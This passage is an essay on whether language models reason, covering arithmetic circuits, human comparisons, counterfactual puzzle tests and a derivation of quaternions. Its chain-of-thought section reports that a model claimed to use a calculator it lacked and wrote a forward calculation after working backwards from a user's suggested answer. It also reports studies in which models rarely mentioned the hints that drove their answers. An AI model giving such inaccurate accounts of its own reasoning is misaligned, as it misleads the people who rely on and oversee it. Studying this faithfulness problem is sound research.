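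McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several whole numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks picks out a set of numbers that includes the answer, and the output is the number common to all the sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to four layers. Both they and Zhong and colleagues may well be right, because whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one procedure depends on how finely we compare their steps. Bechtel and Mundale made the same point about comparing brains.

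A mechanism can also look stranger than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network that multiplies on a clock does so by adding exponents. Earlier analyses of such networks had found a dense tangle of frequencies because they used mathematical tools suited to addition. On a 7-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Engineers with slide rules also multiplied by adding logarithms.

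### Arithmetic in general language models

All these networks were trained only on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar methods in three general language models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%.

The researchers found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral staircase. Height increases with the number, while the position around the staircase repeats in simultaneous cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The cycle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the cycle of 10 gives the last digit. To check that the models use this structure, the researchers replaced a model's activity for a number with the values their formula predicted. The predicted values had most of the effect that copying the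 real activity had in restoring the right answer. The researchers concluded that the models add by a form of the Clock.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, along with two other versions of Llama, and reached a very different conclusion: the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little support to certain answers, and 158 gets the most. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Disabling all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. When the model made a mistake, it generally had enough rules for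 the problem, but they gave the right answer too little support.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one part of a procedure that uses circles. The remaining disagreement is whether the parts amount to a single algorithm. A bag of rules covers more than a lookup table, since it works for sums the model has never seen. But GPT-J's competence at addition is patchy at best. It gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong and, unlike a pupil, would not do better with more paper to work on.

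*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, traces how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. A parallel pathway computes the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

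The model has memorised, as children do, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but it does not carry the 1. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

The part of the network that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also works outside arithmetic exercises. It was active when the model was filling in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model gave 1998 instead. The model also uses sums as intermediate steps. To work out (4 + 5) × 3, it computes 4 + 5 without giving 9 as its answer.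 If reasoning is judged by its generality, this flexibility matters more than whether the model carries digits.

Some networks learn to carry when they do arithmetic. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the spaces to keep track of the carry. The paper suggests that large models usually lack a systematic carry because their training never forced them to learn one. Even so, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds traces of carrying in large models that are adding several numbers. Their internal states form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and within a cluster the states separate according to the carry from the previous column. The clusters alone show only that the information is present, so they could be a by-product that the models don't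 use to reach the answer.

### Intermediate steps outside arithmetic

The Anthropic researchers found more familiar steps when they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing Dallas led to activity representing Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it reached the answer by two-step inference and by association at the same time.

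In another example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The question did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but the parts of the network that represent it were active. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the model had been using an unstated diagnosis to choose the symptom. This was a textbook case, and in a harder example the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

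This result counts against the view of Gottlieb and colleagues that models only associate, because the diagnosis affects the next step much as a hypothesis does. They could reply that a chain of associations can also include an intermediate step. To rule out that explanation, we would need to know whether the model drops the diagnosis when it is given evidence against it.

### The same mistakes and the same effort

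We can also compare how models and people behave. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. People accepted 89% of valid conclusions that were believable but 56% of valid ones that were hard to believe. They accepted 71% of invalid conclusions that were believable and 10% of those that were not. Many had evidently let their beliefs affect how they judged the logic.

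In the 2024 version of their study of content effects, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models and people three tasks: judging whether one statement implies another, judging arguments like those Evans used, and solving a card puzzle invented by Peter Wason. Each card in the puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule might be that a card with a D must have a 3 on its back. To test this rule on cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, the solver needs to turn over the D and the 7. Most people miss the 7, but they do much better with a familiar rule, such as one about who may drink alcohol.

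In all three tasks, models and people did better when the content supported the logic. Models also tended to be less confident about the items that took people longer. In the Wason task, however, the larger models did much better than people and made a different pattern of mistakes. The shared effect of content suggests that both models and people use what they know about the world when they judge an argument, but it doesn't show that they use it in the same way.

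In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule behind a change in a coloured grid. They measured how long people took and how many tokens the models wrote before answering. The models tended to write more tokens on the problems that took people longer. This was true both within each kind of problem and across the different kinds. Arithmetic was among the kinds that took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

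The match with human response times is striking because nobody had trained the models to produce it. It is good evidence that problems place similar demands on models and people, but weaker evidence that both meet those demands in the same way, since a problem that requires more steps will take more effort by almost any method. A truth-table program and a person imagining possibilities would both slow down as an argument got more complicated. Stronger evidence about their methods would come from pairs of problems that take equally many steps by one method but very different numbers by another.

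### Organisation and strategy

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) report a workspace-like structure in language models. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the human mind has a "global workspace" with limited capacity. Many specialised processes run unconsciously and compete for a place in it, and whatever enters becomes available to all the others. A workspace in language models would be a similarity in architecture, which answers and response times reveal only indirectly. Baars meant his theory to explain consciousness, but a shared store of information could help a system reason whether or not the theory is right about experience.

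In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues emphasise differences between how people and models reason. They used research on people to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking one's own progress and changing how one represents the problem. They then looked for these elements in more than 170,000 chains of thought from models and in 54 records of people thinking aloud. The people did more abstract thinking and monitored themselves more, while the models more often worked through surface details one by one. On open-ended problems, where varied strategies helped most, the models tended to fall back on a rigid sequence of steps. However, their results on difficult problems improved considerably when the researchers prompted them to follow the structure of successful attempts.

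This suggests that the models had some of the missing strategies but did not use them unprompted, so part of the difference was in performance rather than competence. The human sample is small, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The study also compares what people said with what models wrote, and either may differ from how they actually reached their answers.

### Do the written steps report the computation?

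The Transformer Circuits Thread study compares one faithful chain of thought with two unfaithful ones, all from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the faithful example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and its internal activity showed it doing so. In one of the unfaithful examples, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the study found no sign of any real calculation.

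In the third case, someone told the model that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its chain of thought presented these steps as a forward calculation that arrived at 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote different steps that led to the new one. When they gave it a false hint about the square root, the model still reached the right answer. The researchers stress that the examples were artificial and that their method leaves out part of the network's activity.

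Other studies test faithfulness on a larger scale by planting a clue and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, using hints such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now well behind the best, so the results for newer models may differ.

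An unfaithful chain of thought can leave out a cause of the answer and still be useful. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes in them and checked whether the final answer changed. It often did on some tasks, so the answer depended on the written steps. On other tasks it seldom changed, which suggests that the answer was already set and the steps had largely no effect on it. The written steps should matter most on problems too long to solve in a single run of the network.

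People also misreport their own thinking. Most of Maier's volunteers failed to mention the swinging cord, but they had still solved the problem. A model's report that it carried the one is a comparable error, and it doesn't show that the model failed to solve the sum. But an unfaithful explanation weakens any argument that relies on the chain of thought as evidence, so Nwadike and colleagues are right to ask for steps that are faithful as well as valid.

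### Reasoning without words

A chain of thought can help a model even when the text is meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the transformers solved two kinds of problem that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. They used the extra runs that came with the dots for computation that didn't appear in the text. They learned to do this only with special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models do the same.

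The model in the glow-stick example, built by Geiping and colleagues, writes no steps at all. Millière and Rathkopf report that it did better on reasoning tests when it could repeat its internal computation more times. They use it to separate two explanations of why writing out steps helps models. A model might need the words themselves, or it might only need more computation. For this model, more computation was enough to improve its results without written steps.

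Shibo Hao and colleagues tried a related method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. An internal state can represent several options at once, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one. On some logic problems that required searching among alternatives, the model seemed to explore several paths at the same time and reject the bad ones later.

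Like people with severe aphasia, such models can work some things out without putting the steps into words. The comparison is limited, because the models learned from text and nobody has shown that their internal states resemble activity in the brain's multiple-demand network. Still, these models show that a model's reasoning need not consist of the sentences it writes. They are also harder to check, since there is no chain of thought to compare with the computation.

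### What likeness would prove

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they could pick up human-like behavior from it even if their internal steps were quite different from ours. Similar behavior is therefore weaker evidence of similar steps than it would be if models had learned independently of us. When a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of an argument, the model may be using a method like ours, or it may have learned that people seldom write down arguments for things they don't believe. Models also use more tokens on harder problems, perhaps partly because writers tend to give longer solutions to them.

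A likeness between a network's steps and ours is better evidence when the network could not have copied it. Nanda's network was trained only on sums, so it did not get its circles from a description of a clock. The small multiplication network learned to keep track of the carry without being given an account of carrying. In such cases the task itself seems to have led the network to a method people had also discovered. An internal likeness in a language model, such as a workspace, is harder to explain as simple imitation, because texts record people's conclusions but seldom how their brains were organised. But training to predict human writing could favour an organisation that resembles the writers' own.

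Because language models are trained on human text, answers like ours are weaker evidence that the models follow similar steps. But this training doesn't show that they have no general method, since a copied method is as real as an invented one. Children who learn to carry from a teacher are no less competent at addition than someone who invented carrying alone.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on whether a model's steps resemble ours. To say that a model understands something is to claim that, if we examined its mechanism, what we found would justify trusting it. Searle would object that a mechanism, however reliable, doesn't amount to understanding. The proposal still works well as a test of competence, and a model that sounds human can fail it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one would satisfy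 a teacher, but it is false. Better evidence that the model can add is that the part of it that finds the last digit of 36 + 59 also helps it work out the year a volume of the journal *Polymer* was published.

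## Do failures on altered problems show that models do not reason?

Someone who can work out 36 + 59 can also work out 37 + 58. Researchers test language models on the same principle. They take problems that models solve and change details that should not matter to a reasoner, such as people's names, the numbers or the order of the alphabet. Sceptics use the results in an argument like this:

1. A system that solves a problem by reasoning should do about as well when the details change and the reasoning stays the same.
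2. Language models often do much worse.
3. Therefore they solved the original problems some other way, probably by matching them to similar problems in their training texts.

The first premise is reasonable only if the change does nothing except make the problem less familiar. But a change can also make a problem longer, harder, or more awkward for a machine to read, and most of the disputes are about whether a particular change did so.

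### Letter strings

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 problems like this, along with puzzles made of digits in a grid and comparisons between stories. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of these tasks, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

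The ordinary alphabet is all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) with a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. Here, if b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most of these problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and in some problems replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell sharply. The gap was smaller on problems with an added complication, such as a reversed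 string, where people got 36% and GPT-4 27%. GPT-4 could always name the next letter in the new alphabets when asked, so the models had not simply misunderstood them.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new alphabets tested counting, which language models were known to be bad at. They tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used them to find each letter's position, which turned b f z t into 5 6 7 8. It then did about as well as people, even with an alphabet the researchers had just made up.

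Its mistakes were also often sensible. Of the 50, 23 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, a slightly higher share than among people's mistakes. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the made-up alphabet. Swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect, but the two rules give different answers for h r q a j.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see that n comes after t. They are right about problems that involve moving one letter along, but trouble with counting better explains failures on problems that skip a letter. GPT-4 got nine wrong out of ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence in this way, and it used a program to measure the gap only in the one it got right.

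People turn a strange problem into a familiar one when they number the letters on a piece of paper, and realising that this would help is part of solving the problem. This is a reply to a sceptic, who could say that the programs did only that.

### Three things that can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use this dispute to illustrate task demands, one of three kinds of auxiliary factor. A task demand is something extra that a test requires. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many letters to move along, but can easily look back at the alphabet. The way researchers run a test can also make its demands unequal. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first,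 they did as well as the people or better.

A limit on computation is another auxiliary factor. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally and then solve it at once with pen and paper. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of abstract puzzles at a low reasoning-effort setting and 88% at a high one, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

The third kind is interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way. In Nanda's network, memorised sums interfered with a general method the network had already learned. Interference is the hardest of the three to detect from answers alone, because the researcher needs to find both mechanisms inside the network.

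### School problems with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, similarly challenged models' mathematical ability. The researchers turned 100 word problems from a popular school-level test into templates, then changed the names and numbers to produce many versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

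The drop was several percentage points for some small models but only 0.3 for GPT-4o, one of the best at the time. Chance alone can produce small differences. A model that gets 90% of such problems right on average will typically score about three points above or below that on a set of 100. The original problems may also have had slightly easier numbers.

Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Remarks like this cut the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from about 95% to 77%, and some weaker models lost far more.

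Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. In 1979 researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers to get an age. They had probably learned that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and the models may have learned the same thing from school problems. The pupils and models that made this mistake were not reasoning well about those problems, but the same pupils could reason about other things.

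These scores are from 2024 models. Changing the names and numbers barely affected the best of them, and later models are much better at mathematics. But a high score on the same templates today would prove little, because the templates have been public for two years and may be in the training data. New competition exams are a fairer test. People did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, but the models that Apple's researchers tested in 2025 did worse, which suggests that some of the models had already seen the 2024 problems.

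### Longer puzzles

That comparison comes from the most widely discussed of these studies, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They gave models puzzles that keep the same rules as they get longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

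Reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium length, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on longer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle nearly every time and failed from about eight discs on. As the puzzles approached the length at which the models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

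*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the study tested how much the models could write as much as how well they could reason. The models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list for 13 discs would not fit. But the list for eight discs would take only about 2,500 tokens, so the limit does not explain why models were already failing at eight discs.

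Small slips are a better explanation. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the solution. It would complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy would fall sharply on longer solutions even though it was no worse at any single move. This would also explain why the method did not help, since a model that already knows the method can still slip when carrying it out. Many people would also make a mistake in 1,023 moves, and the study did not include people for comparison.

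A steady rate of slips doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a much shorter puzzle, in which three actors and their three agents cross a river in a boat that holds two. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The solution takes 11 crossings, and the model went wrong after about four.

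Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. Another explanation is that the river puzzle is harder, because the solver has to try out possibilities and sometimes bring people back, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that gives every move. The *Comment* is right that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. Both explanations may be true, and the river puzzle remains the sceptic's best evidence from this study.

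The *Comment* also pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution. This is a serious mistake in the test, but it does not explain the failure with three pairs.

In another experiment, the *Comment* asked models for a program that would print the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they did well. This shows that they could state the method without listing all 32,767 moves. But it is weak evidence that they worked the method out, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

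### One model, two scores

How a test is set up can also affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A language model can play only with a harness, which van Duijn and colleagues explain is the code around a model that writes its prompts, processes its answers, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened.

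Suppose a model solves 60% of the games with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's model, but nearly all of them with a harness that better manages what stays in the model's context during a long game.

The model could work out the rules of the other games when it had better help managing its record of the game, though anyone who saw only the lower score might conclude otherwise. The lower score is still sensible for comparing models, because a comparison is unfair if one company uses its own setup, but it does not measure the most a model can do.

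The second score belongs to the model and its harness together, which matters if the question is whether the network alone can reason. But people also rely on notes during long problems, and we don't usually credit the notebook with the reasoning. If the harness contained hints about the games, however, it would be supplying some of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

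The sceptic's best remaining argument concerns problems that models get right. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 scored 77%, while people scored 73%.

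Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked the models to state their rules as well as their answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. The colours were coded as numbers, whose size should not have mattered, but Claude Sonnet 4 picked the second smallest of the numbers that appeared least often. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

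About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules given with people's correct answers. The models' stated rules matched the grids they produced in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules were reasonable evidence of how the models got their answers, though not proof.

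Claude's rule is fragile. If someone gave the colours different codes, it would give different answers to the same puzzle, while the intended rule would not. In another puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a rule about size and colour codes that fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. Fragility is a good reason to object to Claude's rule, but it would be chauvinistic to object only because a person would not have thought of it. The rule fits the examples, and the model received the grids as numbers, with no way to tell that their order was arbitrary. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers.

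The same study found the opposite problem when the models had to work from pictures. With programming tools, o3's share of correct grids rose from 6% to 29%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It sometimes understood the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. So a score can overstate a model's ability in one format and understate it in another.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made shortcuts easier to detect by writing 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either had the right rule for a puzzle or got every grid wrong, a 63% average would mean getting all ten right on about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get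 all ten right on only about 1%. The actual result is between these, which suggests that the models had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unsteady one for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the puzzles looked very different. The models had therefore learned something more general than individual puzzles. But the activity was grouped by operation much more than by ideas such as "inside and outside", and the researchers did not show that the models used this grouping to reach their answers.

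### Explanations and excuses

Defenders of language models could respond to every failure by naming another auxiliary factor. Such an explanation is only an excuse unless it predicts which problems the model will fail. The model should also improve when researchers remove the obstacle without giving away the answer. Webb and colleagues' explanation meets this standard fairly well, because GPT-4 improved when it could count and still failed without counting. The output limit is a poor explanation for the eight-disc failures, which happened well within the limit.

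Some of Lewis and Mitchell's other results do not involve counting. In the original digit puzzles, the missing number was always at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position every time they asked. A model trained to continue text may be worse at filling a gap in the middle, but someone would have to test that explanation before using it to defend the model.

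Sceptics need to meet a similar standard, because an altered problem may be harder. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3-mini's score on a set of pattern puzzles based on an intelligence test fell from 86.6% to 17.0% when the puzzles were changed. The new puzzles had longer rules, a wider range of values and uncertain information about what was in the picture. The drop shows a weakness, but it is poor evidence that the model had only been matching familiar patterns.

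People's reasoning also suffers when the details of a problem change. In a 1982 experiment with Wason's card puzzle, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that nearly three-quarters of people chose the right cards when the rule was about the legal age for drinking beer, but hardly anyone did when it was an abstract rule about letters and numbers. The sceptic's argument implies that the people who solved the beer version were not reasoning either.

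Some psychologists reply that the two versions are different tasks, since one is about who might be breaking a rule and the other is about whether a rule is true. They are appealing to an auxiliary factor, which needs evidence as it would for a machine. Researchers look for such evidence by rewriting a problem to make it clearer and checking whether people do better. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tests seven language models the same way, using the original and clearer versions of classic reasoning problems.

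People, like models, can fail to see a mistake after someone points it out. Many do see it, but Wason found that some people went on defending their choice even after they had seen the back of the card they had missed. He concluded that they had reasoned badly about the cards, not that they were incapable of reasoning.

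## Is there only one way to derive quaternions or relativity?

A system that solves an altered puzzle may still have encountered thousands of similar puzzles. A harder test is to have a machine derive an important result that it has never encountered. Relativity is the usual suggestion, but quaternions, a kind of number with four parts, are also a good choice because the mathematics is short. If such results could be derived in only one way, and that way depended on something unique to people, we would have a strong reason to think that advanced reasoning needs a human-like mind. We can look for other ways by working through the derivations.

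### Multiplying triplets

A complex number has the form a + bi, where a and b are ordinary numbers and i² = −1. We can draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper that goes a units across and b units up, so its length is √(a² + b²). Multiplying two complex numbers also multiplies their lengths. For example, (1 + 2i)(3 + i) = 1 + 7i, and the lengths satisfy √5 × √10 = √50.

The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton wanted to do the same with arrows in space. He wrote them as triplets, a + bi + cj, where j is another square root of −1. He wanted to multiply triplets by expanding the brackets term by term, and he wanted the length of the product to equal the product of the lengths, which he called the law of the moduli. B. L. van der Waerden (1976), in *Hamilton's Discovery of Quaternions*, recounts that in October 1843 Hamilton's sons would ask him at breakfast whether he could multiply triplets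 yet, and he had to reply that he could only add and subtract them.

The difficulty is the product ij. If it is a triplet, then ij = a + bi + cj for some ordinary numbers a, b and c. Multiply both sides by i on the left. The left side becomes i(ij) = (ii)j = −j. The right side becomes ai − b + c(ij), and putting in the value of ij again gives:

−j = (ac − b) + (a + bc)i + c²j

The amount of j must be the same on both sides, so c² = −1. No ordinary number has a negative square, so ij cannot be a triplet.

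This proof assumes the associative law, which allows us to regroup i(ij) as (ii)j. An older argument from Adrien-Marie Legendre doesn't need that law. The triplets (1, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 1) have squared lengths of 3 and 21, so their product would need a squared length of 63. If the multiplication rule used only whole numbers, the product would be a triplet of whole numbers, and 63 would be a sum of three whole-number squares. But such a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, while 63 leaves a remainder of 7, and no three of those remainders add up to 7. Van der Waerden thinks Hamilton would probably have given up if he had read Legendre. In 1898 Adolf Hurwitz proved that the law of the moduli is possible only for numbers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 parts.

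Hamilton explained how he got round the difficulty in a letter to John Graves, later published as *Copy of a Letter from Sir William R. Hamilton*. He had tried ij = 1 and ij = −1, and neither worked. When he squared a triplet, he noticed that the lengths came out right if he dropped the term containing ij. That tempted him to set ij = 0, but this seemed "odd and uncomfortable". Then he saw that the term would also disappear if ji = −ij, because the square contains ij and ji in equal amounts. He called the product ij "k" and left open whether k was zero.

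Multiplying two different triplets gave him the answer. With Legendre's numbers, the calculation is:

(1 + i + j)(4 + 2i + j) = 1 + 6i + 5j − k

Without k, the squares add up to 1 + 36 + 25 = 62, which is one short of 63. The coefficient of k is −1, and its square is the missing 1. Hamilton did the calculation using letters instead of numbers and found that the square of this coefficient always equals the shortfall. So k had to be a new unit, at right angles to the other three.

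The other products followed quickly. For example, ik = iij = −j, and k² = ijij = −iijj = −1. In this table, the row gives the left-hand factor:

| × | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i** | −1 | k | −j |
| **j** | −k | −1 | i |
| **k** | j | −i | −1 |

Hamilton then checked that the length of the product of any two quaternions equals the product of their lengths. He had to give up the commutative law, since ij and ji are not equal.

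Other people had come close by different routes. In 1748 Leonhard Euler found a formula that turns the product of two sums of four squares into another sum of four squares, which is the law of the moduli for quaternions. In 1840 Olinde Rodrigues published rules for combining rotations in space that amount to multiplying quaternions. Hamilton described a second route of his own in *Researches respecting Quaternions* (1848). He took a row of eight moments in time and defined three ways of rearranging them. Doing any one of these twice swaps the first four moments with the last four, and so does doing all three in turn. If the swap stands for −1, the three rearrangements obey the rules for i, j and k.

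### Trying every table

A computer could find the same table by trying every possibility. Suppose there are four units, 1, i, j and k, and that multiplying by 1 changes nothing. That leaves nine products to fill in. If each must be one of the eight signed units (±1, ±i, ±j and ±k), there are 8⁹ = 134,217,728 possible tables.

The computer keeps a table only if it is associative and has no zero divisors, which are nonzero numbers whose product is zero and which make division impossible. At a million tables a second, the search would take a little over two minutes. Only Hamilton's table and its mirror image, in which all six products of different units have the opposite sign, would pass. Replacing k with −k turns one into the other.

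We can see why without running the program. There are only eight signed units, so the powers of i must eventually repeat, and i must satisfy an equation such as i⁸ = 1. We can split any such equation into factors that contain nothing higher than i². If there are no zero divisors, one of these factors must be zero, so i² must equal some multiple of i plus an ordinary number. This means i² can't be ±j or ±k. It also can't be 1, because then (i − 1)(i + 1) = 0, and it can't be i or −i, because then i(i − 1) = 0 or i(i + 1) = 0. The only value left is −1, and the same argument applies to j² and k².

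The product ij cannot be 1, because multiplying by i on the left would then give −j = i, which is false. Similar steps rule out −1, ±i and ±j, so ij must be k or −k. If ij = k, then k² = −1 means that ijij = −1, and multiplying by i on the left and j on the right gives ji = −ij. The remaining products follow as they did for Hamilton. Choosing ij = −k instead gives the mirror image.

The proof also makes the program practical. The program only has to check 27 regroupings for the associative law and confirm that i², j² and k² are all −1, instead of testing infinitely many pairs of numbers for zero divisors, which a computer can't do.

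This search is to Hamilton's route roughly what a truth table is to a rule of inference. It is slow and unselective, and no mathematician would do it by hand, but it gives the same answer for good reasons. It is easy only because someone has already chosen four units and allowed ij to differ from ji. None of the 1,296 tables with three units passes, and neither does any of the 262,144 tables with four units and the commutative law.

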